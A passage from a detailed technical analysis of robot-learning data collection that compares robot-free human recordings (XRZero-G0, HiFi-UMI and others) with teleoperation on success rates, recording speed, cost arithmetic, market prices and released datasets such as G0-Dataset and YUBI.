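Wang, Huang and colleagues also found some support for the first half of the anchoring explanation. Their robot picked up bananas and grapes, which appeared in the human demonstrations but not in the teleoperated episodes. A policy can therefore learn about an object from human demonstrations and combine that knowledge with movements learned on the robot, though π0.5 had probably seen bananas in earlier training.

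### A mixture with more teleoperation

Other developers use quite different proportions. *PRIME W0* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Lumos Robotics that was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot demonstrations. Of those hours, 60% came from teleoperation, 30% from people recording with UMI-style handheld grippers, and 10% from simulation.

Much like the XRZero-G0 team, Peng and colleagues use teleoperation as the main source of high-quality movements and handheld recordings to add variety in scenes and positions. Their handheld devices have only wrist cameras, so the researchers randomly hide the other camera views during training to teach the policy to work with or without them. XRZero-G0's head camera is meant to make this unnecessary.

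The proportions can't be compared directly with the 10:1 ratio because Peng and colleagues counted hours of data for a general model, while Wang and colleagues counted episodes of particular tasks. Some of the teleoperation data also came from public datasets, so the 60% may partly reflect what was available. A laboratory could start with a model trained mostly on teleoperation data, then teach it a new task using ten human recordings per robot episode, which is close to what the XRZero-G0 team did.

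PRIME W0 succeeded in an average of 78.1% of attempts on five kinds of real-robot task, compared with 69.1% for π0.5. Peng and colleagues tested the effect of adding parts of the model and stages of training, but they didn't vary the proportions of data, so their results don't show whether their 2:1 mixture in favour of teleoperation is better or worse than the reverse.

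## How much time and money the method saves

A person wearing the XRZero-G0 rig finishes a task in roughly half the time an operator needs to steer a robot through it with a leader arm. Wang and colleagues timed both methods at three levels of difficulty and report these averages:

| Task difficulty | Leader arm | XRZero-G0 | Time saved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35 s | 15 s | 20 s | 2.33× |
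| Medium | 75 s | 40 s | 35 s | 1.88× |
| Hard | 120 s | 70 s | 50 s | 1.71× |

X Square Robot reports that the rig was also faster than VR teleoperation, but it gives speed-ups only over the leader arm. It says the leader arm is slower because people have to translate their movements into those of a robot with different joints, and VR is slower because the controllers give no feel for the object.

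The speed-up shrinks as tasks get harder. Across the three averages, teleoperation takes roughly 12 seconds plus 1.55 times as long as the rig. If this held for longer tasks, the speed-up would fall toward 1.55. Three averages are weak evidence for a trend, but a laboratory recording long tasks may not get a speed-up of 2.33.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how much practice they had with either method, and practice can matter a great deal. *HumanoidUMI* (2026), a study of recording for humanoid robots, compared robot-free recording with a teleoperation system called TWIST2, using one experienced operator and one who had received ten minutes of instruction. On two tasks without walking, the robot-free method produced about 2.2 times as many valid recordings in ten minutes as TWIST2, close to the XRZero-G0 result for simple tasks. On a task that involved walking,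 the novice recorded 61 valid deliveries without the robot and one with it. A company that hires new operators might therefore gain more from robot-free recording than a test with experts would suggest.

### Episodes per hour

At their fastest, Wang and colleagues' operators recorded 93.2 episodes an hour, or one every 39 seconds. If these were simple tasks of 15 seconds each, the other 24 seconds went on work such as putting the objects back and starting the next recording. Teleoperators have to reset the scene too. Adding 24 seconds to both methods would raise the time per episode from 35 to 59 seconds for teleoperation and from 15 to 39 seconds for XRZero-G0, reducing the speed-up from 2.33 times to 1.5.

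A peak rate is also a poor guide to output over a full shift, because operators may slow down as they tire, an effect the researchers didn't measure. If 85% of recordings pass the checks, 93.2 episodes an hour yield about 79 usable ones.

However, timing only the task itself misses some of the time that teleoperation takes. *HiFi-UMI* found that a usable teleoperated episode took several times as long to obtain as a robot-free one, partly because of safety checks and hardware recovery. *Duet* (2026), a study of two robots working together, measured total collection time per successful recording. Teleoperation averaged 228.4 seconds, and direct human demonstration was 5.4 times as fast. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar advantage of about five times, averaged over operators and tasks.

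Staffing can widen the gap further. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation occupied two people and yielded 38 episodes per person-hour, against 214 for one person recording video of their own hands. The figures can be taken apart:

214/38 ≈ 1.75 × 1.6 × 2 ≈ 5.6

The people doing the task by hand finished each episode 1.75 times as fast, close to XRZero-G0's speed-up on hard tasks. They also spent 1.6 times as much of each hour recording and needed half the staff. They had no grippers to hold or backpacks to wear, so XRZero-G0 might not do as well, but the example shows how a modest gain in speed can lead to a large saving in labour.

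### Three versions of "twentyfold"

The factor of 20 has three meanings. In the body of the paper, it is the price difference between robot-free and teleoperated data. In X Square Robot's June announcement, it is the reduction in real-robot data. In the abstract, Wang and colleagues apply it to the cost of a whole training set, writing that a combination such as 10:1 matches real-robot data "while reducing acquisition costs by a factor of twenty".

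Press reports described the savings differently. The Robot Report and Help Net Security's *X Square Robot open sources its robot-free data collection framework* repeated the claimed reduction in real-robot data. In China, *“具身数据采集难”成行业瓶颈* (2026), on the financial website 中金在线, repeated the abstract's claim that the 10:1 mix cuts the cost of training data to a twentieth. In *国内首个！具身数采「黑箱」正式开源*, the technology journalist 齐 (2026) wrote that the method cuts the use of real-robot data by 90% and the total cost to a twentieth. These two figures can't both be right if the price of a robot episode stays the same, because the remaining 10% of the robot episodes would already cost a tenth of the original total.

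### What the mixes cost

The cost of a training set is easy to calculate if one teleoperated episode counts as one unit:

cost = R + cH

R and H are again the numbers of robot episodes and human recordings, and c is the price of one human recording relative to one robot episode. The baseline of 500 robot episodes costs 500 units. If c is 1/20, the 10:1 mix costs

50 + 500/20 = 75 units

which is 6.7 times cheaper than the baseline. That is a large saving, but only a third of what the abstract promises.

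The 50 robot episodes in this mix cost 50 units, a tenth of the baseline, so the saving couldn't exceed tenfold even if a better rig made human recordings free. A twentyfold saving would require a total cost of 25 units, which the 500 human recordings already reach without any robot episodes. The abstract's figure would therefore be right only for a training set with no real-robot data.

The 1:1 mix costs 525 units, 5% more than the baseline. If the higher success rates hold up, it is a cheap way to improve a policy when a laboratory already has the robot data.

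| Price of a human recording (c) | Cost of the 10:1 mix | Saving over the baseline | Cost of the 1:1 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 50 | 10× | 500 |
| 1/20 | 75 | 6.7× | 525 |
| 1/10 | 100 | 5× | 550 |
| 1/5 | 150 | 3.3× | 600 |
| 1/2 | 300 | 1.7× | 750 |

Wang and colleagues don't specify whether their figure of one-twentieth is per episode or per hour of data. If it is per hour, and a human episode is half as long as a teleoperated one, c falls to 1/40 and the mix cuts the cost by a factor of 8, still below the limit of 10.

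At c = 1/20, robot episodes account for two-thirds of the cost of the 10:1 mix. Halving the price of human recordings would reduce the total from 75 units to 62.5, while halving the number of robot episodes would reduce it to 50. The researchers' plan to look for the smallest workable amount of robot data is therefore a better way to cut costs further than building a cheaper rig, provided that the policy still works with fewer than 50 robot episodes.

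The same formula gives the saving in operator time if c is the ratio of recording times. On simple tasks, c is 15/35, or 0.43, and the baseline takes 1.9 times as long to record as the 10:1 mix. On hard tasks, c is 0.58 and the baseline takes 1.5 times as long. Recording time on the robot falls tenfold however much human recordings cost, not counting any time the robot spends replaying them as a check. For a laboratory where several people are waiting to use one robot, this may matter more than saving money.

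### Where a price of one-twentieth could come from

The difference in recording speed accounts for only a small part of the claimed price difference. If an hour of recording cost the same with either method, c would be about 1/2. For c to be 1/20, an hour of teleoperation would have to cost roughly 9 to 12 times as much as an hour with the rig, depending on the difficulty of the task. Wang and colleagues attribute their estimate to equipment maintenance, platform development and "human operational constraints", but they don't give a cost for any of these or a price for the rig.

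For a human recording to cost a twentieth as much as a robot episode, the other costs of teleoperation (the robot, repairs, engineering and floor space) would have to be nine times the operator's wages. This assumes that each method needs one operator on the same wage, that the rig halves the recording time and therefore the wages per recording, and that the rig itself is free. With the 5.6-fold labour saving from the hand-video comparison, those other costs would need to be only about two and a half times the wages.

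Either is possible for a company that includes the cost of developing its own robots. AgiBot World, with its 100 robots and 4,000-square-metre facility, must have had high costs besides wages. But a university laboratory that already owns a robot, and would keep it for testing anyway, can leave out most of these costs. Its c could be closer to 1/5 or even 1/2, and the rig would be an additional expense.

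### What the market charges

Market prices provide an independent check on the savings. *具身数采隐性账本高昂* (喻, 2026), a report from an industry event in Shanghai, gives prices of 500 to 1,000 yuan for an hour of teleoperated data and about 100 to 200 yuan for an hour of robot-free data. *数采商眼里的具身智能* (黄, 2026), an investigation for the business magazine *Caijing*, gives the same range for real-robot data and attributes it to equipment and labour costs.

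In the middle of these ranges, teleoperated data costs 750 yuan an hour and robot-free data 150, a ratio of five to one. If a human episode is also half as long, c is

(150/750) × (1/2) = 1/10

and the 10:1 mix saves five times. Taking the ends of both price ranges and the measured recording times, c could be anywhere from about 1/23 to 1/4, for a saving of between 7 and 3 times. A twentieth is therefore within the range that market prices allow, but near its favourable end.

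These prices are only a rough guide to XRZero-G0. They include the seller's profit, and "robot-free" includes simpler equipment than a headset with three training cameras and two grippers. Prices are also changing fast. One data supplier told 黄 that single-camera recordings had fallen from more than 200 yuan an hour to a little over 100 in a year. Some data sold for a few yuan an hour but had been resold so many times that nobody could tell where it came from. A laboratory that bought such data to lower c would probably spend much of the saving on checking it.

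The saving also depends on where the data is recorded. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a quote of $117 (about 800 yuan) for an hour of teleoperated data in China, and $290 for the labour alone in North America. Where wages are high, they make up more of the cost of both methods and the price of the robot matters less, so c moves towards the ratio of working time. This makes a twentieth harder to reach in California than in Shenzhen.

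The same paper is a good example of the itemised account that the XRZero-G0 paper lacks. In DataFarm, an AI coding agent rebuilds a task in simulation and a video model makes the results look like camera footage. Zhang, Ma and colleagues separate the one-time costs of a new task from the cost of each further episode:

cost of N episodes = $21 + $5 + $0.80N

The $21 pays for the agent to set up the task, and the $5 pays for preparing the video model. The $0.80 per episode covers simulation, video and review, including failed attempts. A hundred episodes cost $106, or $1.06 each. With a similar formula for XRZero-G0, a laboratory could calculate how many recordings it would need before the rig recovered its cost. DataFarm's data costs $107 an hour, so people with wearable equipment are still much cheaper at Chinese market prices of roughly $15 to $30 an hour.

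### Costs after recording

The price of recording doesn't include much of the work that follows. Li Yonglu, a robotics researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said at the Shanghai event that first-person video can cost as little as 40 to 50 yuan an hour to produce, but that processing it costs about as much again, according to 喻. People still have to cut long videos into tasks and describe them in words. XRZero-G0 needs the same cutting and labelling, plus replays that take up time on a real robot, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether their figure of 1/20 includes any of this work. If processing doubled the price of a human recording from 1/20 to 1/10 of the price of a robot episode, and added little to the price of the robot episode itself, the saving from the 10:1 mix would fall from 6.7 times to 5 times.

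Variety also adds to the cost. Li pointed out that companies selling data want to record as much as possible in one place, because finding a new location and sending people there takes time, while the people who train models want different places and tasks. The peak of 93.2 episodes an hour probably comes from recording in one place. Recording the same number of episodes across 30 homes would take longer, yet access to places like homes is one of the main reasons to record without a robot.

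Training and testing can cost far more than the data. By one industry estimate in the same article, a company spends 10 to 20 times as much on computing to train a model as it spent on the usable data. At that rate, making the data 6.7 times cheaper lowers the combined cost of data and training by only 4% to 8%. The estimate is probably for training a large general model. Adapting an existing model with 550 episodes should need much less computing. Testing still requires real robots, no matter how the training data was recorded. Li described one round of evaluations in which dozens of people and more than a hundred robots worked two shifts a day for two months.

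## Whether real-robot data is needed at all

Wang and colleagues based their mixing experiments on the hypothesis that teleoperated episodes remain "indispensable as a kinematic anchor", because human recordings don't capture a robot's motor delays and friction. In July 2026, three months after their paper, Simple AI's *HiFi-UMI* disputed this. It names XRZero-G0 as a system that reduces the share of real-robot data without eliminating it, and argues that robot-free recordings have needed real-robot data only because they weren't accurate enough.

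XRZero-G0's own robot-free tests couldn't settle the matter, because they had no matched policy trained on teleoperated episodes. Simple AI ran that comparison.

### A more accurate recording device

The operator wears two cameras and a motion sensor on the head and, on each hand, a glove-like gripper with two broad fingers. Each gripper carries a cube printed with markers. After the session, software calculates the head's path by SLAM and finds the cubes in the head cameras' images. It then calculates each gripper's path with the same chain of matrices as in a headset system, with the cube in place of the controller.

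Because the software runs after the session, it can use later frames to correct earlier pose estimates, whereas a headset has to estimate each pose immediately. The software doesn't correct drift by recognizing places it has seen before, because the operator has moved things on the table in the meantime, so the head's estimated path can drift by centimetres over a long recording. This does little harm to a policy that learns movements relative to the gripper's current pose.

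Simple AI's researchers compared the result with a base-station tracker and found an average position error of 3 millimetres over about two metres of head movement. Each hand also has two fisheye cameras that together cover about 200 degrees, for a total of six cameras. One electrical trigger fires all the sensors within 40 microseconds of each other. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 0.02 millimetres in that time, compared with 5 millimetres during a 10-millisecond mismatch.

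Simple AI's device has a small and uncertain advantage over XRZero-G0 in position accuracy. The *HiFi-UMI* comparison table lists about 3 millimetres for Simple AI's device and about 4 for XRZero-G0, with a warning that such figures come from different tests and show only the order of magnitude. If accuracy explains why Simple AI could do without robot data, better timing is a more likely reason than the 1-millimetre difference in position accuracy.

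### The comparison with teleoperation

The test robot had two seven-joint arms fitted with the same grippers and wrist cameras as the recording device. Simple AI's researchers trained three models on each of four tasks: wiping a stain with a towel, folding a shirt, inserting a remote control into a storage box, and sorting a fruit and a vegetable onto different plates. For each model, they used the same starting point, training recipe and robot software, and changed only the source of the task data.

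The models included π0.5 and LingBot-VA, a world-action model that predicts the next stretch of video and then the movements that would produce it. For StarVLA-QwenPI, the researchers attached an untrained action module to a model of images and text, so this model had no earlier training in controlling a robot, unlike the models in the XRZero-G0 experiments.

The researchers tested each policy 40 times on each task, for a total of 960 attempts. They fixed the tasks, time limits and trained policies beforehand. One person loaded the policy and another arranged the objects. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task and the result stayed in place for two seconds.

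| Success rate, human recordings / teleoperation | StarVLA-QwenPI | π0.5 | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt folding | 52.5 / 60.0% | 77.5 / 80.0% | 65.0 / 65.0% |
| Remote insertion | 52.5 / 50.0% | 85.0 / 77.5% | 42.5 / 50.0% |
| Wiping and sorting combined | 50.0 / 52.5% | 73.8 / 70.0% | 60.0 / 57.5% |
| All four tasks | 51.3 / 53.8% | 77.5 / 74.4% | 56.9 / 57.5% |
| Difference over all tasks | −2.5 points | +3.1 points | −0.6 points |

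Neither source of data gives consistently better results. The largest differences in the table are 7.5 points, or three attempts out of 40, and they go in both directions. The StarVLA-QwenPI result matters most to the argument, because the model had no earlier robot training that could have made up for the missing real-robot data. It learned to control the arms from human recordings alone and did about as well as the same model trained on teleoperation data.

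### How close to equal?

With 160 attempts per policy, the approximate 95% interval for a difference in success rates is

d ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/160 + p₂(1 − p₂)/160)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and d is p₁ − p₂. For StarVLA-QwenPI this gives −2.5 ± 10.9 points, so human recordings could be as much as 13 points worse than teleoperation or 8 points better. The margin is 9.4 points for π0.5 and 10.8 for LingBot-VA. For a single model, then, a real difference of about 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

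Agreement across the three models makes it less likely that replacing teleoperation with human recordings greatly lowers the success rate. In total, the policies trained on human recordings succeeded in 297 of 480 attempts, as did those trained on teleoperation. The average difference of zero has a margin of error of about 6 points, which accounts for chance in the attempts but not in the training. Narrowing the margin to 5 points for a single model would take roughly 740 attempts per policy.

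These tests are still much stronger evidence than XRZero-G0's 10:1 result, for which the margin was probably about 25 points. They address a different question, though, because Simple AI compared human recordings with teleoperation and didn't test the two together. Adding 50 teleoperated episodes to the human recordings might have raised π0.5's 77.5% further. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can do without robot data on these tasks, but it doesn't show whether a small amount would still be worth having.

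### Ten times as many recordings

The human recordings matched teleoperation, but each task had 3,200 of them and only about 300 teleoperated episodes. The gap in hours was smaller, with 10 to 20 hours of human recordings and 3 to 7 of teleoperation. Simple AI's researchers acknowledge the mismatch and describe the experiment as a comparison of two practical ways to produce data.

They also trained π0.5 on different numbers of human recordings for the remote insertion task, with 40 attempts for each policy:

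| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 400 human recordings | 37.5% |
| 800 human recordings | 65.0% |
| 1,600 human recordings | 70.0% |
| 3,200 human recordings | 85.0% |
| 6,400 human recordings | 82.5% |
| About 300 teleoperated episodes | 77.5% |

With similar numbers of episodes, policies trained on teleoperation did far better than those trained on human recordings. The human recordings matched teleoperation somewhere between 1,600 and 3,200 episodes, so one teleoperated episode was worth roughly 5 to 11 human recordings on this task. Each policy was tested in only 40 attempts, so the true ratio could lie outside that range.

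This gap is evidence against the claim that accurate human recordings are as good as robot data. But part of it may come from the test room. The operators recorded all the teleoperated episodes there and none of the human recordings, so only the teleoperated policy was trained on data with that table, lighting and background. Training a policy on 300 human demonstrations recorded in the test room would show how much of the gap remains.

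If a human recording is worth between a tenth and a fifth of a robot episode, the 500 human recordings in XRZero-G0's 10:1 mix are equivalent to about 50 to 100 robot episodes. Adding the 50 real robot episodes gives a total of 100 to 150, far fewer than the 500 in the baseline. This suggests that the scores matched because the tasks were easy or the tests were small, although the ratio comes from a different device and task.

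The number of recordings needed also reduces the saving. At mid-range Chinese market prices of 150 yuan an hour for robot-free data and 750 for teleoperation, the human recordings for one task would cost about 1,500 to 3,000 yuan and the teleoperated episodes about 2,250 to 5,250. The saving would be about 35% to 45%, far less than a 20-fold reduction.

### Was accuracy the reason?

Simple AI's researchers acknowledge that they didn't vary the accuracy of their recordings. They could have trained one policy on the original data and another on the same data with added tracking errors. Without that test, their results show that recordings of this quality can be enough, but not that less accurate ones would have failed.

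One of their measurements suggests that a millimetre of error matters little. They gave LingBot-VA the real future video, so that it only had to predict the movements, and compared its predictions with the robot's actual movements. The typical position error was 24 millimetres after training on human recordings and 22 after training on teleoperation. Both are several times the tracking error of either recording system. The comparison is rough, because errors early in a reach matter less than errors at the moment of contact.

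A towel-folding experiment also makes high accuracy look less essential. *HandUMI* (2026), from Mu Robotics and several universities, describes a hand-worn gripper tracked by a PICO 4 Ultra headset, much like the one in XRZero-G0. Three people recorded 562 usable demonstrations of folding a towel in half, less than two hours of data. After training on these recordings, ACT, a small model with no earlier robot training, folded the towel in 12 of 20 attempts. π0.5, fine-tuned on the same recordings, succeeded in 7 of 20, a difference that chance could explain.

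These recordings were much less precise than Simple AI's. On the computer's clock, the tracking data ran about 40 milliseconds ahead of the target time for each frame. The team also had to shift some recordings up by 1.9 centimetres because of a faulty camera calibration, and 31 of those stayed in the training set. These errors evidently didn't prevent a robot from learning to fold a towel, though they may have caused some of its failures.

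The number of demonstrations mattered here as well. ACT failed all 20 attempts when trained on only the first 101 demonstrations, although the later recordings also came from different sessions and calibrations. π0.5 without fine-tuning also failed all 20, which confirms that the fine-tuned version learned the task from the human recordings. The HandUMI team didn't train a policy on teleoperated folding, so nobody knows whether robot data would have raised the success rate above 12 out of 20.

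### Movements that the robot can follow

An accurate recording can still be useless to a robot that can't perform the movement. The best evidence comes from *VISTA* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of handheld data by China Telecom's AI institute and several partners. *VISTA* replayed recordings on a simulated robot and scored each from 0 to 100. The score multiplies three measures: the smoothness of the recorded path, the robot's distance from colliding with itself, and how closely its gripper followed the path at the worst moment. One bad result therefore lowers the score even when the other two are good.

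They then picked two sets of 50 recordings of someone placing a stapler, with average scores of 35.5 and 99.2. Both sets had perfect scores for smoothness, and they differed mainly in how well the robot could follow them. The policy trained on the low-scoring set grasped the stapler in 11 of 20 attempts but never finished the task. The policy trained on the high-scoring set grasped it in 13 attempts and finished the task each time.

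Chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 0 to 13, and the two sets were the same size. The comparison also tests filtering directly, which is a test XRZero-G0's quality pipeline lacks. But because it compares two extremes, it exaggerates the benefit of cleaning up an ordinary dataset. The low-scoring recordings were still usable on a different robot, the Galaxea R1 Pro, where they received higher scores and a policy trained on them completed the task in some attempts.

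Some of the success that Simple AI's researchers attribute to accurate tracking may therefore come from replaying every recording in simulation, a stricter check than XRZero-G0's inverse kinematics filter.

Yang and colleagues also trained a full model, starting from π0.5, on handheld recordings and tested it on 20 real tasks. It succeeded in 59.8% of 400 attempts, compared with 52.8% for π0.5 fine-tuned on the same recordings. This extends robot-free task training well beyond Simple AI's four tasks. But every policy in the comparison learned from handheld data, so the results don't show how well training on teleoperated data would have worked.

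### Matching what the cameras see

Simple AI uses head cameras to help with tracking during recording, but its policies receive images only from the four wrist cameras. This avoids the mismatch in XRZero-G0's head view, where human recordings show sleeves and robot recordings show metal arms. Human and robot recordings look much more alike from the wrist, especially when both use the same gripper.

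Leaving out the head view is risky with ordinary wrist cameras. In a simulated benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 82.0% of attempts with a main camera and wrist cameras, but in only 13.1% with ordinary wrist cameras alone. Wide-angle wrist cameras raised this to 59.4%. Simple AI's 200-degree coverage may therefore have let its researchers drop the head view without losing too much performance.

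Even if the two companies' tracking is equally good, their choice of cameras could explain why they reached different conclusions, but neither has tested this.

### Can more data replace the robot?

Simple AI's researchers also trained StarVLA-QwenPI on 4,000 hours of human recordings of other tasks before training it on the four test tasks. Its success rate rose by 18.1 percentage points, from 51.3% to 69.4%. The 95% interval runs from about 8 to 29 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. On remote insertion, the model did better with 800 task recordings after this extra training than it had with 3,200 without it.

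During the early training, the model's errors in predicting recorded movements fell by an average of 41% on ten new tasks. They fell quickly for moving utensils but slowly for folding cloth. Placing objects made up more than a third of the 4,000 hours, while folding textiles made up less than 1%. Adding a wider range of movements would probably help more than adding hours of the same few.

The 69.4% policy used no robot data at any stage, and it did better than the 53.8% policy, which was trained on teleoperation without the 4,000 hours. But this isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of task data, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the improved model on teleoperated episodes. A policy trained that way might have gained just as much from the better start.

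An earlier project relied more on volume. In *RDT2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 10,000 hours of data with handheld grippers, much of it in over 100 homes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these recordings and on images and text, without any robot data. The model then controlled two makes of arm that were not in its training data, in new rooms and with new objects. The tasks were simple: picking up an object, putting it in a container, wiping, shaking a bottle and pressing a key.

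The model could do all five without task-specific training, but the researchers concede that its success rate "is not high". For harder work, such as folding a shirt or opening a zip, they still fine-tuned it on 200 demonstrations per task, even after 10,000 hours of general recordings. According to *HiFi-UMI*, RDT2 also has an optional version that adds a small amount of real-robot data when a particular arm has to work reliably.

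Liu and colleagues measured how the model's prediction error on its training data, called the loss, fell as they added parameters (N) and data (D):

loss = 2.11 + 4,375/N^0.44 + 179/D^0.225

The last term is the part of the loss that more data can remove. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.225), or about 22, times as much data. The formula doesn't predict success rates, which can rise quickly once a policy becomes precise enough to grasp an object. Still, it suggests that collecting more data is, by itself, a slow way to make up for missing robot data.

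### Correcting mistakes without a robot

Besides recording demonstrations on a real robot, people can run a policy on it, see where it goes wrong, take over and record a correction. Simple AI's researchers noticed that after training on human recordings, LingBot-VA moved more smoothly but sometimes needed several tries to grasp the remote. They suggest that the recordings need more examples of recovering from a bad grasp.

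In *HIL-UMI*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for such weak spots without moving the robot. An operator performs the task with a handheld gripper while the policy receives the camera images and predicts ten possible movements. If the operator's movement differs too much from the predictions, the policy probably hasn't learned what to do at that point, and the operator records another demonstration from there.

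On a table-clearing task, Han and colleagues' robot-free corrections scored about five points higher than corrections made on the real robot, on a 100-point scale that gives partial credit. They also took 73 milliseconds per recorded frame instead of 413. However, each policy made only ten attempts, and the robot-free method also had a system for favouring the most useful moments in the data, which the robot-based method lacked. The result is promising, but the test is too small to show that robot-free corrections are better. A person holding a gripper also can't discover problems that arise only when the robot's arm moves, such as a motor that responds late.

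### An experiment to settle the argument

Three explanations remain for why Simple AI didn't need the robot data that Wang and colleagues thought indispensable. Its recordings may have been more accurate, it may have had more of them, or its tasks may not have needed robot data as an anchor. Existing studies differ in all three respects, as well as in their robots and cameras, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right.

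A laboratory could separate them by starting with Simple AI's recordings and making some of them worse in software. It could add tracking errors typical of a headset, such as 5 millimetres and 1.2 degrees, along with a 20-millisecond delay between pictures and poses. The errors should drift and jump as real ones do, because a policy can average out random jitter. The laboratory would then train policies on every combination of four choices:

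| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Original or degraded |
| Number of human recordings | 300 or 3,200 |
| Task | Towel folding or remote insertion |
| Teleoperated episodes added | 0 or 50 |

That makes 16 policies. Testing each one 160 times would take 2,560 attempts, or about 43 hours of robot time at one minute per attempt. The operators should record the teleoperated episodes outside the test room. Otherwise, policies trained on those episodes might do better because the episodes showed the room, rather than because they were recorded on the robot.

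If accuracy is the explanation, the 50 teleoperated episodes should help policies trained on degraded recordings and make little difference to the others. If volume is the explanation, they should help policies trained on 300 recordings but not those trained on 3,200, whatever the recordings' accuracy. If the need for robot data depends on the task, they should help with inserting the remote but not with folding the towel. If they help by a similar amount in all eight comparisons, Wang and colleagues were right that robot data provides something human recordings lack, even though a policy can work without it.

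## The released dataset and what followed

X Square Robot announced G0-Dataset together with the recording system in June 2026. The dataset contains more than 2,000 hours of human recordings and, according to Help Net Security, covers 3,000 tasks. Wang and colleagues report that the most common tasks include folding towels, clearing desks and organizing objects. Thousands of others are rare, a pattern known as a long tail.

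### How much data each task has

Dividing 2,000 hours by 3,000 tasks gives an average of 40 minutes per task, but with a long tail most tasks have much less. As an illustration, suppose a task's hours are inversely proportional to its rank, a common pattern in long-tailed data:

hours for the task at rank r = 233/r

Setting the constant to 233 gives a total of 2,000 hours. The most common task would then have 233 hours, and the top three together would make up about a fifth of the dataset. The median task would have just over nine minutes. Only about 350 of the 3,000 tasks would reach the 40-minute average.

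Nine minutes is enough for about 37 recordings of a simple 15-second task, or eight of a hard 70-second one. Wang and colleagues trained their grasping policies on 300 to 500 recordings. At 15 seconds each, 500 recordings take 2.1 hours, and only about 110 tasks in this example would have that much. If the real distribution is similar, a laboratory could train a towel-folding policy directly on the dataset but would need its own recordings for most other tasks. Recordings of rare tasks could still help with general training, since putting an unusual object on a shelf takes much the same movement as putting a common one there.

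The number of tasks also depends on how finely the company divides them. Tidying a desk could count as one task or as several. Ohkawa and colleagues make a similar choice when they count every labelled step as a separate "demo", which gives them 25.5 million demos in 5.56 million episodes.

### What X Square Robot released

In its announcement, X Square Robot linked to the XRZero-G0-3K dataset on Hugging Face, a site where companies and researchers share models and data. A Hugging Face user's profile confirms that they published it under the company's account. It may be only part of the full dataset. *X Square Robot открыла XRZero-G0* (2026), a post by the user unclestephen on a Russian Linux news site, describes it as part of G0-Dataset, while the company's announcement presents it as the open dataset.

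The "3K" in the name could refer to 3,000 tasks, hours or episodes, so the name doesn't settle the question. Tasks would fit the published description best. If it means episodes, which last 15 to 70 seconds each, the download would contain only about 12 to 58 hours, or at most 3% of the dataset. The download could also be the first of several parts. Hugging Face's *Releasing physical AI data & models*, a guide for companies that publish robot data, notes that very large datasets may need to be split because the site's limits apply to each repository.

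The download's size, file format and licence are still unconfirmed. So are the sensor streams it contains, including the touch and sound data that X Square Robot lists. Anyone with access to the files could check these details by opening a few episodes.

Help Net Security reports that the code is under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. That licence doesn't necessarily cover the recordings, which are on another site.

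It is also unconfirmed whether the code repository holds the hardware designs, inspection pipelines and training methodologies that X Square Robot promised. The Robot Report repeated the list without itemizing the repository's contents. The "hardware designs" could be printable files for the grippers and controller mounts or just drawings, and the "training methodologies" could be working code with all its settings or a description of the method. What the repository holds determines whether another laboratory can rebuild the system or has to redesign parts of it.

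### Other open datasets of 2026

G0-Dataset is large compared with handheld recording datasets from before 2026, but other groups have since announced collections of similar size or much larger. Ohkawa and colleagues describe 54,560 hours of recordings with their YUBI grippers and say they are releasing the full dataset. Simple AI released HiFi-UMI-2K, a 2,000-hour selection from the more than 20,000 hours described in *HiFi-UMI*. *OpenNeoData* combines recordings from five kinds of robot and two families of handheld devices. All of its devices have touch sensors.

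| Dataset | Hours | Episodes | Tasks | Average per task | Format | Data licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0-Dataset | 2,000+ | Unconfirmed | 3,000 | 40 minutes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| YUBI | 54,560 | 5.56 million | 1,300 | 42 hours | LeRobot | Unconfirmed |
| HiFi-UMI-2K | 2,000 | 482,100+ | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | LeRobot | CC BY 4.0 |
| *OpenNeoData* | 5,000+ | 200,000+ | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | LeRobot | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |

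The LeRobot entry for HiFi-UMI-2K comes from Claru's *HiFi-UMI-2K*, a listing by a company that sells robot data.

YUBI has 27 times as many hours as G0-Dataset and 63 times as many hours per task. Collecting the data took 363 people, working in shifts around the clock at 44 desks, more than six months. An earlier version of the project by Ohkawa and colleagues had 8,434 hours and 119 tasks, recorded at 22 desks.

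Those hours come from few places, though. Ohkawa and colleagues count 44 environments, one for each desk. HiFi-UMI-2K has less than 4% as many hours but covers more than 110 scenes. The original UMI's cup test suggests this variety matters. X Square Robot didn't say in its announcement how many places G0-Dataset covers.

HiFi-UMI-2K also differs from G0-Dataset in that Simple AI's researchers selected its 2,000 hours of recordings to balance tasks, scenes and types of manipulation, as they explain in *HiFi-UMI*. This gives rare tasks a larger share of the training data. A model trained on randomly drawn G0-Dataset recordings would get far more examples of common tasks, such as folding towels, than of rare ones. Users of G0-Dataset could correct for this by drawing rare tasks more often, but they would then repeat the same few recordings many times.

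HiFi-UMI-2K's CC BY 4.0 licence lets anyone use and redistribute the dataset, even commercially, if they credit the source. The licence for *OpenNeoData* excludes commercial use and requires people who share adapted versions to use the same terms. Until X Square Robot's data licence is clear, a company can't safely assume it may train a commercial model on G0-Dataset.

### Does training on a large collection help?

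The best evidence that such a collection is useful comes from YUBI. Ohkawa and colleagues took π0.5 and trained it for one pass through 8,434 hours of their recordings, a step known as pre-training. They then trained it further on recordings of specific tasks. For comparison, they trained the standard π0.5 on the same task recordings without the extra step. A two-armed Franka robot made 20 attempts at each task with each policy:

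| Result | Without YUBI pre-training | With YUBI pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Put socks in place | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Grasped small gripper parts | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Grasped and sorted the parts | 2 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

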